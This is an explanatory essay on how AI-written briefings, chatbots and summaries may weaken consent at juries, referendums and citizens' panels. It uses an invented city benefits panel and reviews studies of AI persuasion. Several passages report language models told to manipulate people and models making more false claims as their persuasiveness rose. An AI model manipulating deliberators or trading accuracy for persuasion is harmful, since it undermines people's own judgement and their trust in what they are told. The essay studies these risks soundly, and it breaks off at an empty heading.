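# Keeping Human Consent Meaningful When AI Shapes Deliberation: Juries, Referendums and Citizens' Panels

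## What a consent checkpoint is and where AI enters it

A consent checkpoint is a rule that a decision cannot take effect until a group of ordinary people has agreed to it. The most familiar example is the jury trial, in which the state cannot convict a defendant until the jurors agree. Referendums on constitutional amendments often work the same way, and so would a panel of residents whose approval a city needed before it changed a policy. The people who must agree are the deliberators, and whoever needs their agreement is the proposer. The proposer may be a prosecutor, a government, a company or, in time, an AI system.

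Such rules assume that deliberators can make up their own minds about what the proposer wants. But a language model can now write the briefing that deliberators read beforehand, answer their questions and summarise their discussions, and the proposer may supply the model. If many deliberators rely on a single text or system (a shared source), its errors reach all of them at once. A checkpoint could therefore stay in law, with people still casting votes, and protect them less than it used to.

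### Three forms of checkpoint

| | Trial jury | Binding referendum | Sortition panel with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A small group, often twelve, after a random draw and a screening for bias | Every eligible voter who turns out | Some dozens to several hundred people from a lottery, usually balanced by age, sex, region and education |
| What they receive | Evidence and argument from both sides, within limits that a judge enforces | The ballot question, often an official leaflet, and whatever campaigns and media put out | A briefing, expert witnesses and time for questions |
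| How they decide | Private discussion, then a verdict that is usually unanimous or close to it | A secret individual vote, usually by simple majority | Discussion with a facilitator, then a vote under a rule set in advance |
| What a refusal does | An acquittal ends the prosecution; if jurors cannot agree, there is no conviction, though the prosecutor can usually try again | The law stays as it was | The proposal does not take effect, though the proposer may revise it and return |

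For AI, the second row matters most. Jurors hear the case in one room, and a judge controls what reaches them there. Voters in a referendum take their information from anywhere. Panel members are in between, since the organisers control the briefing but members can look things up on their phones when they go home in the evening.

The third and least established form is sortition, or selection by lottery, which today usually means citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* reports over 1,000 such processes worldwide, but describes them as informing decisions, a weaker role than making them. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate is typical. According to Vergne in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, its 150 members met over seven long weekends and produced 149 proposals. The government and parliament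 then chose what to do with them.

A body is a consent checkpoint only if its refusal stops the proposal; otherwise it is advisory. An advisory vote can still help the proposer, because a yes lends support and a no brings only embarrassment. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) gives the example of Hungary's Voks 2025, a government-run consultation on Ukraine's accession to the EU. It was officially non-binding and took only weeks to organise and run, yet it lent popular legitimacy to the government's veto position in Brussels. Legal force does not guarantee scrutiny. In Qatar's constitutional referendum of November 2024, which abolished elections to the legislative council, 90.6 percent voted yes only a few weeks after the emir had announced the ballot.

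Some writers would give lottery-chosen bodies much more than an advisory role. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy*, a draft its author posted for comment on a sortition blog, proposes that elected legislators propose bills and short-term juries of around 500 to 1,000 people make the final choice among them. The reasoning is that most people can judge a film even though they cannot make one, so proposing should rest on expertise and deciding on equality. A commenter objected that legislators could keep popular ideas from reaching a jury, and the author responded by letting any single legislator put forward a bill. That reduces the problem without removing it. Every checkpoint has some version of this problem, because the power to refuse proposals gives deliberators no control over which ones reach them.

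### One proposal in seven stages

In an invented city, caseworkers decide who receives hardship benefits. The welfare department wants an AI system to decide every claim and human staff to hear only appeals. A city ordinance bars the system from starting until two thirds of a 60-resident panel, or 40 people, vote for it. The system runs on a general-purpose language model that the department's staff already use for their own writing.

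The first stage is *framing the question*. "Should the city use AI to decide claims faster and more consistently?" and "Should software replace caseworkers in deciding who gets help?" describe the same plan but will probably get different answers. A language model can produce hundreds of wordings, and the department could test them on survey respondents and keep the one that does best. A model can also redraft the plan itself cheaply. Altman points out that a citizens' initiative used to need lawyers who could write a text that would survive judicial review, and that a model now produces one in seconds. This also lets a proposer who has lost come back soon with a new version.

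The next step is *choosing people*. The city invites residents at random, and a second draw among those who accept balances the panel. Software typically handles the second draw, and AI could also write the invitations or predict who will respond to them. According to Altman, campaigns already use such predictions to find the citizens who are easiest to persuade to sign a petition. Applying the same technique to an invitation list would bias the panel before its members began deliberating.

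For the *briefing*, someone has to turn a long technical audit into a few pages that all 60 members will read. Suppose the audit found that the system wrongly refuses 3 claims in 100 overall, but 9 in 100 from people with irregular earnings. An AI-written summary that kept only the first figure would contain no false statement but omit what many members most need to know. Altman worries about this in referendums, where short summaries of complex laws can leave voters feeling informed without understanding the trade-offs. AI can also improve a briefing. Vergne proposes that assembly members use open-source models to translate expert evidence, bring up hidden counter-arguments and run simulations.

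In the *questions and answers*, a member asks what happens to a family while its appeal is pending. The answer may come from an official, an expert, a chatbot that the organisers provide, or one the member uses at home. This is already happening in part. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* workshop takeaways describe an assembly on climate policy with fifty randomly chosen residents of a Seoul district. Other citizens sent in opinions through an online platform, where AI helped them clarify what they meant. AI also sorted the submissions to show which views were widely shared, pulled answers from the news and condensed the comments for the members. In the invented city, there is a further problem if the panel's chatbot runs on the same model as the benefits system, because members who ask about the system's faults are then relying on the model behind it for answers.

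*Discussion* normally takes place at small tables with a facilitator. AI can transcribe, prompt quiet members, moderate, and tell each table what the others said. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, sees this kind of synthesis as a way to involve tens of thousands of people while keeping the small groups. Some designs go further and have AI speak for participants. Habermolt, a Singapore project also among the Cooperative AI Foundation's examples, builds an agent that learns a user's views and argues for them in online deliberations. The user can read what the agent said and correct it.

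At the *drafting and vote* stage, the panel may attach conditions, for instance that a caseworker must review every refusal. An AI system that drafts those conditions from the notes of ten tables has to judge which remarks amount to a common view and which to leave out. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's and tended to reflect a narrower range of moral views than exists in the world. This doesn't show that models summarise other people's views unfairly, but it is a reason to check. Members can vote without AI, although nothing prevents them from asking a model how to vote.

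The last stage is the *effect*. With 44 votes in favour the system starts work, and with 35 the caseworkers carry on. AI can still enter here, because the department may use it to turn the panel's conditions into operating rules and to report on its own compliance. The vendor may also replace the underlying model a few months later, so the system the panel approved no longer exists. Or the department may call the software "decision support" and have one clerk approve its output in bulk. That would bypass the ordinance while leaving it in force, much as plea bargains have replaced many jury trials.

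### The argument from gradual disempowerment

The strongest general reason for wanting such checkpoints is a worry about how institutions will behave once they no longer depend on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well, though nothing in their nature guarantees it. According to the paper, people keep these systems in line both deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and without trying to, because the systems run on human work and thought.

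They think the second may matter more for states. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers, clerks and an educated workforce, and it needs most people to obey the law without being forced. Officials can use discretion in applying a harsh rule, and soldiers can refuse an order. They point to rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources, depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them. If AI came to do most of the work, generate most of the tax revenue and run much of the security apparatus, states everywhere could come to depend less on their citizens, without anyone planning it. Each firm or ministry that kept slower and costlier human staff would fall behind those that did not. Elections could go on as before while politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was.

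The invented city is a small example of this. At present it cannot pay benefits without caseworkers, and a caseworker who finds a rule cruel can interpret it generously, complain or resign. Once the system decides every claim, the department needs little from residents, and the panel's approval is one of the few things it still needs. A checkpoint is meant to replace the lost practical dependence with a legal one. Kulveit and colleagues do not propose checkpoints specifically, but their remedies include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and faster, more representative and more robust democratic processes.

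They expect rules that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and they think success depends on international coordination because places that adopt such limits may fall behind places that do not. Each rule also gives up some of the value that AI could provide, and the more it gives up, the greater the incentive to get round it. If automation would save the city ten million a year, each refusal by the panel costs the city that amount every year, and someone will keep track of the loss. The council could also repeal the ordinance, whereas it could never have voted away its need for caseworkers.

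Their warning about direct democracy is harder for anyone designing a checkpoint to deal with. Giving individuals more power over the state protects them from it, but also leaves the state more exposed to shifts in culture, and AI may come to write and select much of a culture's content. They are unsure whether direct democracy would satisfy citizens' preferences better in the long run. If AI shapes what residents read and whom they confide in, a popular vote carries that influence into law with fewer people along the way who might object.

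Altman raises the same fear about initiatives and referendums. In his imagined European country of 2029, AI drafts a mass-deportation initiative, runs the signature drive and sends each voter a different message, and the measure passes with 58 percent. His claim that such tailored messages are "vastly more effective" than broadcast ones needs evidence, and a good many measurements now exist. His warning applies less to a veto than to an initiative, because a manipulated majority can use an initiative to make new law. If the benefits panel is manipulated into withholding its veto, the city does what it would have done without a panel. The manipulation still does harm, because the department can now say that the residents chose this, and critics will find the decision harder to reopen.

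### Calls for public consent to advanced AI

The most widely signed demand for public agreement concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, reported more than 15,000 signatures on 22 October 2025, while Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, puts the number at over 133,000. Rost also reports that the House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026, and that prominent researchers regard building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent as an impermissible imposition.

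Des Browne, a signatory and former UK Defence Secretary, describes the second condition as "widespread public consent" in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Consent differs from buy-in, which a pollster could measure, because it needs someone to ask a question and someone with the standing to answer it. The statement does not specify who would be asked, in what words, or how many would have to agree.

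The available polls show that the public wants more caution than it is getting. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites one in which 63 percent of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. Austin objects that the actual rules come instead from arrangements such as the voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026, which neither a legislature nor a public vote had approved.

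Several writers want lottery-chosen bodies to fill that gap. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) were early advocates of a global citizens' assembly on AI. Landemore's plan of August 2026 has three tiers: a consultation through the big AI platforms within months, then live online deliberation with AI facilitators, then national assemblies and referendums that feed a global assembly. A month later, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) proposed an assembly independent of both labs and governments. They argue that rivals who would each accept a slower pace won't trust one another to keep to it without a witness they all believe. Vergne proposes standing assemblies, with parallel juries on safety, economic transition and rights.

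Few of these bodies would be checkpoints in the strict sense. One Project's *How to Make AI* does call for assemblies with authority to set binding goals and constraints. Landemore, by contrast, compares the text her process would produce to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which has gained influence over decades. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* questions the emphasis on sortition and deliberation, and favors studying how AI affects the lasting publics through which democracies already act.

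Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, would give assemblies questions of value and acceptable risk, and later reviews of whether institutions acted legitimately. Diagnosing a technical failure requires specialists and speed, and an emergency leaves no time to convene an assembly, though one can set limits on emergency action in advance. By that division, the benefits proposal is a good candidate for a panel, because the city has to decide how many wrongful refusals it will accept in exchange for faster payments and can take some months to do so.

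## What makes a yes count as consent

Suppose 44 of the 60 residents on the invented city's panel vote for the AI benefits system, enough for it to start. Those 44 people may still not have consented in a sense that gives anyone else a reason to respect the result. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp drew this distinction for medicine in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). A signed form may satisfy a hospital's rules even if the patient understood none of it. They defined consent in the fuller sense as an autonomous authorisation, which a person gives intentionally, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others.

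The philosopher Onora O'Neill doubted that anyone could consent to every detail of a treatment, because any description leaves something out. On her account, asking for consent is worthwhile because it gives reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. To have that assurance, patients need some control over how much information they get and must be able to withdraw their consent.

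Medical consent is an imperfect model for a public vote. A patient decides about her own body, while jurors decide about somebody else's liberty, and most panel members will never claim hardship benefit. The 16 residents who voted no did not consent to anything. Theories of deliberative democracy try to explain why people who lost the vote, or took no part in it, should accept the result. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) summarizes the tradition as holding that a decision's legitimacy comes more from the quality of the reasoning that led to it than from a count of preferences. Participants need relevant information, a roughly equal chance to be heard and a willingness to change their minds, and outsiders must be able to trace the outcome back to the discussion. On Jürgen Habermas's stricter view, discussed in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem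 of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026), a legal norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discussion. No real body meets that standard, though some come closer than others.

Together, the two literatures suggest four conditions a reviewer can check: understanding, real alternatives, the power to refuse, and freedom from deception and manipulation.

### Applying the four conditions

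To understand a proposal, deliberators have to know what a yes would do, who would be worse off and how uncertain the forecasts are. How much understanding a reviewer can reasonably expect depends on the body. Few voters in a referendum read the law in question, and many follow a party, a union or a well-informed friend. A fair minimum is that voters can easily tell from the ballot question what would change, and can find out more without relying on the proposer. A panel has weeks to study one proposal, so its members should be able to explain how an error rate that is low overall can be much higher for people with irregular earnings.

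Jurors have to understand the standard of proof as well as the evidence. Judges usually say little about what "reasonable doubt" means, and Chakravarti points out in *AI is showing up in court cases* that each jury must work it out through discussion. A juror might see a model's estimate that guilt is 95 percent likely, but Chakravarti argues that jurors need to consider the quality of their doubt as well as its quantity, because a doubt may call for more discussion or show that the evidence falls short.

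A jury always has a real alternative, since it can acquit. In a referendum the alternative is usually the existing law, which is a real option as long as the government can keep applying it. Panels are more likely to lack a real alternative, because the proposer often controls what happens after a refusal. If the department lays off half its caseworkers before the vote, members are choosing between the new system and an office that can't pay anyone on time. A yes-or-no question can also leave out intermediate options, such as letting AI approve claims but leaving every refusal to a person. If nobody told members about that option, those who would have preferred it have not really chosen full automation.

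The power to refuse depends on people's personal circumstances as well as the law. Jurors deliberate in private and voters mark a secret ballot, but panel members may have to raise their hands in front of a facilitator paid by the department, and some of them may depend on the department for their own income. Repeated proposals can also weaken the power to refuse, because the panel has to refuse every time to block something that needs approval only once. O'Neill's point about withdrawal is relevant here. Voters can repeal what they approved, and a city could let its panel reopen the decision when the vendor replaces the model. A jury cannot take back a conviction, so the defendant's right to appeal has to partly substitute for withdrawal.

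Deception is easy to rule out in principle, but the rules against it vary. Courts have perjury laws and rules of evidence. Referendum campaigns are much less regulated, although courts have occasionally annulled votes over misleading official information. Citizens' panels have only the rules their organisers set. Manipulation is harder to define than deception, and much of the worry about AI depends on how it is defined.

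### Persuasion and manipulation

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, define persuasion by language models broadly, as any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Some older definitions of manipulation require intent, but this one covers any output likely to have the effect, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether a language model intended to manipulate.

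The department is using rational persuasion if it tells the panel that the new system pays most claims in two days and attaches evidence that this is true. It is manipulating the panel if it says the vendor's offer expires on Friday when it does not. The summary that gives only the overall error rate is harder to classify. Each of its sentences is true, but it misrepresents the audit, and on this definition that can be enough to make it manipulation.

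El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because one conversation often contains both kinds of influence. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence about exercise and also shames the client about their body. They also accept emotion as a proper part of reasoning, so a reviewer cannot simply screen it out. For example, a mother's account of waiting six weeks for money may be the most relevant thing the panel hears.

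In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) criticizes the usual criteria for manipulation. One common model places manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, but plenty of harmless influence lies there too, such as dressing well for a job interview. Another popular idea is that manipulation is hidden influence. Klenk points out that if the hidden part is how the message was produced, then all undeclared AI text is manipulative, including an accurate translation. The definition also misses shaming, which can be manipulative even though the target can see what is happening.

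Klenk prefers a criterion of indifference. Roughly, influence is manipulative when the person exerting it chooses whatever works and does not care whether it gives the other person reasons. This would cover a department that tested many wordings and kept the most popular. The winning text could still be accurate, so the criterion may condemn too much. But it focuses on how the proposer chose the message, and that process leaves records a reviewer can ask for.

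A reviewer has to look at a message and its effect separately, as a later study by a team that overlaps with El-Sayed's shows. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harm in the process from harm in the outcome. An attempt to manipulate wrongs a person even if it fails, because it tries to get round their judgement. Whether it also leaves them worse off depends on what they then believe or do. In nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques with some participants. For others, they gave it a covert goal but told it not to deceive, and a control group read one-sided information cards. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently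 predict how successful it was.

We therefore can't tell from a transcript full of manipulative cues whether anyone's vote changed, or from a large shift in opinion whether anyone was manipulated. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of belief change "persuasive efficacy" because good arguments may have caused some of the change. Explaining how a chatbot arrived at its answers wouldn't answer either question. Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI and Democracy*, stress that interpreting a model is a different task from finding out what effect it had, which requires a comparison.

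A change of mind does not in itself damage consent, because deliberation is meant to let people change their minds. Suppose a panel member initially opposes the new benefits system. She asks a chatbot how often caseworkers make mistakes and learns that they wrongly refuse 7 claims in 100, more than twice the new system's overall rate. She checks the figure in the audit and votes yes. Her consent is better than it would have been without AI. Cases like this may be common. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and reports that in two large experiments most of the persuasion came from facts and evidence.

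Conversely, another member may favour the system from start to finish because his briefing left out the one figure that would have changed his mind. His consent is worse than hers, but a reviewer who only measures changes of opinion will miss him. El-Sayed and colleagues give a similar example of someone who follows sound advice to feed a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

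### The objection that deliberation was never independent

A sceptic can accept all of this and still ask what is new. Jurors have always heard evidence that lawyers selected and arranged. Governments write ballot questions, parties tell voters what the questions mean, and the organisers of a panel choose its experts. According to Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, even judges adopt opinions written by others, since clerks ghostwrite the vast majority of American judicial opinions. If those decisions can still be the judges' own, it is hard to see why a panel's decision stops being its own when software has drafted the briefing.

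The objection is right that no deliberator has ever been free of influence, and no jury in history could have met a standard that required such freedom. But older institutions put limits on influence. In a trial, each lawyer faces an opponent who can cross-examine and a judge who can interrupt, and everyone hears the same argument. The useful comparison is between those safeguards and any that surround an AI system. People who think AI is different usually point to its scale, its role as a shared source, or the proposer's control over it.

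Scale is the weakest of these when it means only that AI is cheap. Simon cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI, against $100 for traditional campaigning, once the cost of reaching people is included. That saving is real but not transformative, and it matters little for a panel of 60, since a determined company could always have lobbied the members one by one. El-Sayed and colleagues make a better argument, about how AI interacts with people. A model can adjust to each reply and work in small steps over a long conversation, and nobody reviews most of what it writes. A good barrister also adjusts to jurors' reactions, but does so with opposing counsel present.

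Arguments that are easy to produce may also do harm. Re observes that legal systems have relied on persuasive argument being scarce. Making a good case for a bad position takes time and money, so people often don't try. When anyone can get a polished brief for any conclusion, easy cases start to look hard. A panel that reads two equally fluent submissions learns less from their fluency than it would have ten years ago.

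Shared sources also predate AI. Every voter may get the same official leaflet, and every juror hears the same instructions from the judge. A majority is less likely to correct a mistake in either, because everyone has received it. But the leaflet is public, so opponents can read and answer it. Sixty private conversations between panel members and one chatbot could all lean the same way or repeat the same error, without producing a common text for opponents to answer. Weinberg raises a related concern, that background material tailored to each person may leave people in the same discussion working from different facts.

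Control by the proposer is the most serious difference, and it applies to all three kinds of checkpoint. Prosecutors also control much of the evidence, but they have a duty to disclose it, and the defence can call its own witnesses. A panel has no comparable automatic protection when its briefing, chatbot and meeting notes all come from the department that wants a yes. Public bodies may not know what they have bought. Weinberg describes institutions that lack the staff to assess these tools and routinely waive their right to audit them or exercise it poorly. The city could fix much of this by letting someone else choose and run the panel's AI.

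AI may even bring deliberation closer to the ideal than lawyers and officials did, if nobody with a stake in the result controls the AI. Re imagines courts in which both sides always have the best available argument, however much they can pay, and a neutral system writes a dissent to every ruling before the judges decide. Weinberg expects plain-language summaries and translation to narrow the gap between experts and everyone else. Even then, deference might remain a problem. Avery cites research in which people deferred to AI on morally complex decisions and felt less responsible for them. People also defer to doctors and judges, so the difference is one of degree, but a checkpoint exists to make somebody other than the proposer take responsibility.

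### Volokh's persuasion test

A more radical answer to the worry about influence is to treat success in persuading as proof of quality. Volokh (2019) proposed this for AI judges in *Chief Justice Robots*, at a time when no program could write a decent brief. His test is a competition in which a program and, say, ten average human performers each carry out ten tasks, and a panel of experts rates the results without knowing which are the computer's. If the program does at least as well as the average human, it is good enough for the job, regardless of how it works internally.

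For judging, the task is to write opinions, and the experts might be retired judges. Volokh argues that a program that can write persuasive briefs could also draft opinions for a human judge. It could then draft an opinion for every plausible outcome and select the one it rates most persuasive. If judges regularly adopted these drafts, Volokh sees little reason not to let the program decide.

Volokh uses persuasion as the criterion because people disagree about what is fair, wise or legally correct, and a single reader often finds several answers defensible. Each reader can at least say whether an opinion convinced them. Volokh knows that persuasion has a bad name, but he replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled advocates, and that if they accept an argument, it is hard to know what more anyone could ask.

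He limits the claim. For questions of fact, he would test the program on cases where the organisers already know who is lying. He says the test in its ordinary form cannot be run on jurors, because they give no reasons. He also concedes that it is a poor way to judge predictions, since a program might win only because the evaluators are bad at predicting too. The benefits panel's decision depends largely on predicting how the system will treat people over several years. Its members may also have only a single briefing, from the side that wants their vote, unlike retired judges choosing blind among eleven opinions.

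Even among experts, persuasiveness is evidence of soundness only if sound conclusions are easier to argue for than unsound ones. Re expects AI to weaken that link, because it can produce convincing arguments for almost any result in a contested case. Readers might then side with whichever opinion they read first, or last.

An experiment on AI judges shows the danger of being easy to persuade. In the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*, the researchers describe using real appeals that had split the judges in Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States. Four language models of varying quality argued both sides, and other models decided. The stronger advocate won 90 percent of the most uneven contests, according to Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*. The experiment didn't test people, but one of the researchers raises two concerns that apply equally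 to human deliberators: a very persuadable decision-maker gives different answers when the arguments change, and favours whoever can afford the best advocate.

Other critics reject judging AI by its output at all. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge could accurately predict a good judge's ruling and still be undesirable, because it would base its prediction on correlations among features such as syntax patterns. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) calls AI legal interpretation an attractive facade, and says that society accepts judges' opinions because judges reason in a principled way from the sources to a conclusion. Avery describes a woman contesting a fine in a small-claims court. A machine might reach the correct result, but by offering her a hearing, the court also promised that a responsible person would listen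 to her argument and stand behind the answer.

Volokh could reply that this argument applies equally to human judges, since nobody can inspect their reasoning either. That dispute is still open for judges, but it is easier to settle for consent. A doctor who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation has not obtained her consent, and a model that correctly predicted the votes of all 60 residents would not have obtained theirs. The city needs the residents to make the decision themselves, and it needs the decision to be good. Volokh's contest is still useful in preparing for that decision. Organisers could ask independent experts to compare AI-written and human-written briefings without knowing which is which, provided the experts score them on accuracy and completeness and not on how many readers each one won over.

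### Questions for a reviewer

1. If the deliberators refuse, does the proposal stop, and how soon can the proposer bring it back?
2. On the day of the vote, is there a workable alternative, and do the deliberators know about any options in between?
3. Can they say in their own words what they are agreeing to, who could lose by it and what remains uncertain?
4. Who wrote, paid for or configured each thing they read or consulted, and does the proposer control any of it?
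5. Which facts count most heavily against the proposal, and did the deliberators get them in time to use them?
6. Would the proposer be willing to show them how it chose its message?
7. How many of them relied on the same text or model, and could opponents see what it told them and reply?
8. Can they reopen the decision if the proposal changes or the facts turn out to be wrong?

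## Estimating how far AI can move the people who decide

Suppose again that the benefits system in the invented city, which needs 40 of the panel's 60 votes, gets 44. If AI-written material moved five members from no to yes, it decided the outcome. Nobody can rerun the panel without AI to find out, but experiments can show whether a shift of that size is likely. Well over 100,000 people have taken part in such experiments, most of which follow a similar plan. Participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Some then talk to a chatbot told to argue for one side, while a control group talks to a chatbot about something unrelated. Everyone rates the policy again, and the difference between the groups is the persuasion effect.

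A shift on that scale changes someone's vote only if it crosses the midpoint. A 13-point rise does this for a person who starts at 45 but not for one who starts at 10. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 30. A 13-point shift then raises support from 50 to about 67 percent, and a 7-point shift raises it to about 59. If the curve centres on 25, because most people start out opposed, the 13-point shift raises support from 20 to 34 percent. So on a contested question, each point on the scale adds roughly one percentage point to the vote, or slightly more. It adds less when most people hold firm views at either end.

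### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with the best human persuaders the researchers could hire. The team, largely from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations. In the first three, each person discussed one of ten British policy proposals, typically for about 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a human or a model. The researchers told the models to argue with facts and evidence. The models moved people by about 13 points, more than any group of human persuaders did.

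| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift against the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited laypeople | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Years of fieldwork, and the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues and had about 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
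| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two 4-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying its replies | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool showed debaters what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but the gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance.

Debaters had averaged 54 words a reply and taken about 95 seconds to write them, whereas the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write only about 55 words and take about 92 seconds per reply, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Length and speed changed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

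Organisers of a checkpoint can use this result because they often control the pace. An official who reads AI-written testimony aloud speaks at human speed, and a page limit caps the number of claims in a briefing. But the slowed AI still moved people by nearly 10 points, so holding AI to human pace leaves it as persuasive as a gifted advocate.

The right comparison therefore depends on what AI replaces. If the welfare department would otherwise have sent nobody to talk to the panel, a persuasive chatbot might gain it 13 points. If it would have sent a skilled speaker to each member, the gain is more like 4 to 6 points, and there may be none if the chatbot argues at a human pace. Reports of AI persuasion usually give the larger figure, which is right for judging how exposed deliberators are to one-sided argument but overstates what AI adds to a process where people already argued hard.

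### Why facts persuade, including false ones

An earlier and larger study, published in *Science*, had already linked persuasion to the volume of information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The models were given one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or supplying facts and evidence. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about the person added less than half a point, which weakens the common fear that AI will sway voters by exploiting their individual weaknesses.

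Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Fact-checking rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate, but the accuracy of one version of GPT-4o dropped from 78 to 62 percent when its instructions emphasised facts. The researchers also estimated that a model combining every persuasive feature would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30 percent of its claims inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product, since one model made more false claims when told to make things up but persuaded no better.

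Participants were poor at noticing false claims. In the contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a partner's claims that were false and the participant's sense that the partner had lied. Nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes, but a panel that has the same claims on paper for several weeks could check all of them. This is one reason to expect smaller effects on panels, if someone does the checking.

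Persuasiveness also varies by model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. An estimate for one model may therefore be wrong for the one that replaces it.

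### Candidates, ballot measures and petitions

In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during real election campaigns. More than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements in tests from the 2016 and 2020 elections. Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved a little over two points, and the effects in Canada and Poland were around ten points, according to a news summary carried by Brewminate.

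The companion test is more relevant to referendums. It covered a state ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, and the same summary reports shifts of roughly 10 to 14 points. Much of the difference is probably because most Americans had spent years forming a view of Trump, while few had thought much about psychedelics policy. This suggests that AI could sway voters more easily on an obscure constitutional amendment than in a presidential race. However, the participants were volunteers who knew they were in a study with a chatbot, and, as an expert told Science Media Centre Spain, Lin and colleagues did not measure how anyone voted.

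Later work did measure actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. Participants counted as signatories only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Conversations with the models raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

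Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, how much the AI changed opinions was almost unrelated to how many signatures it produced (correlation 0.05). Instructing the AI to supply facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but increased signing the least of eight strategies, though still by 16 points. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and increased signing mainly among people who already had.

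Mobilising supporters helps a proposer more at some checkpoints than at others. It helps little once a jury or citizens' panel is sitting, because every member has to vote. In a referendum turnout counts, so a campaign could win by mobilising its own side without persuading anyone. Mobilising could help even more when a proposer needs signatures to get a question onto the ballot.

### Written text

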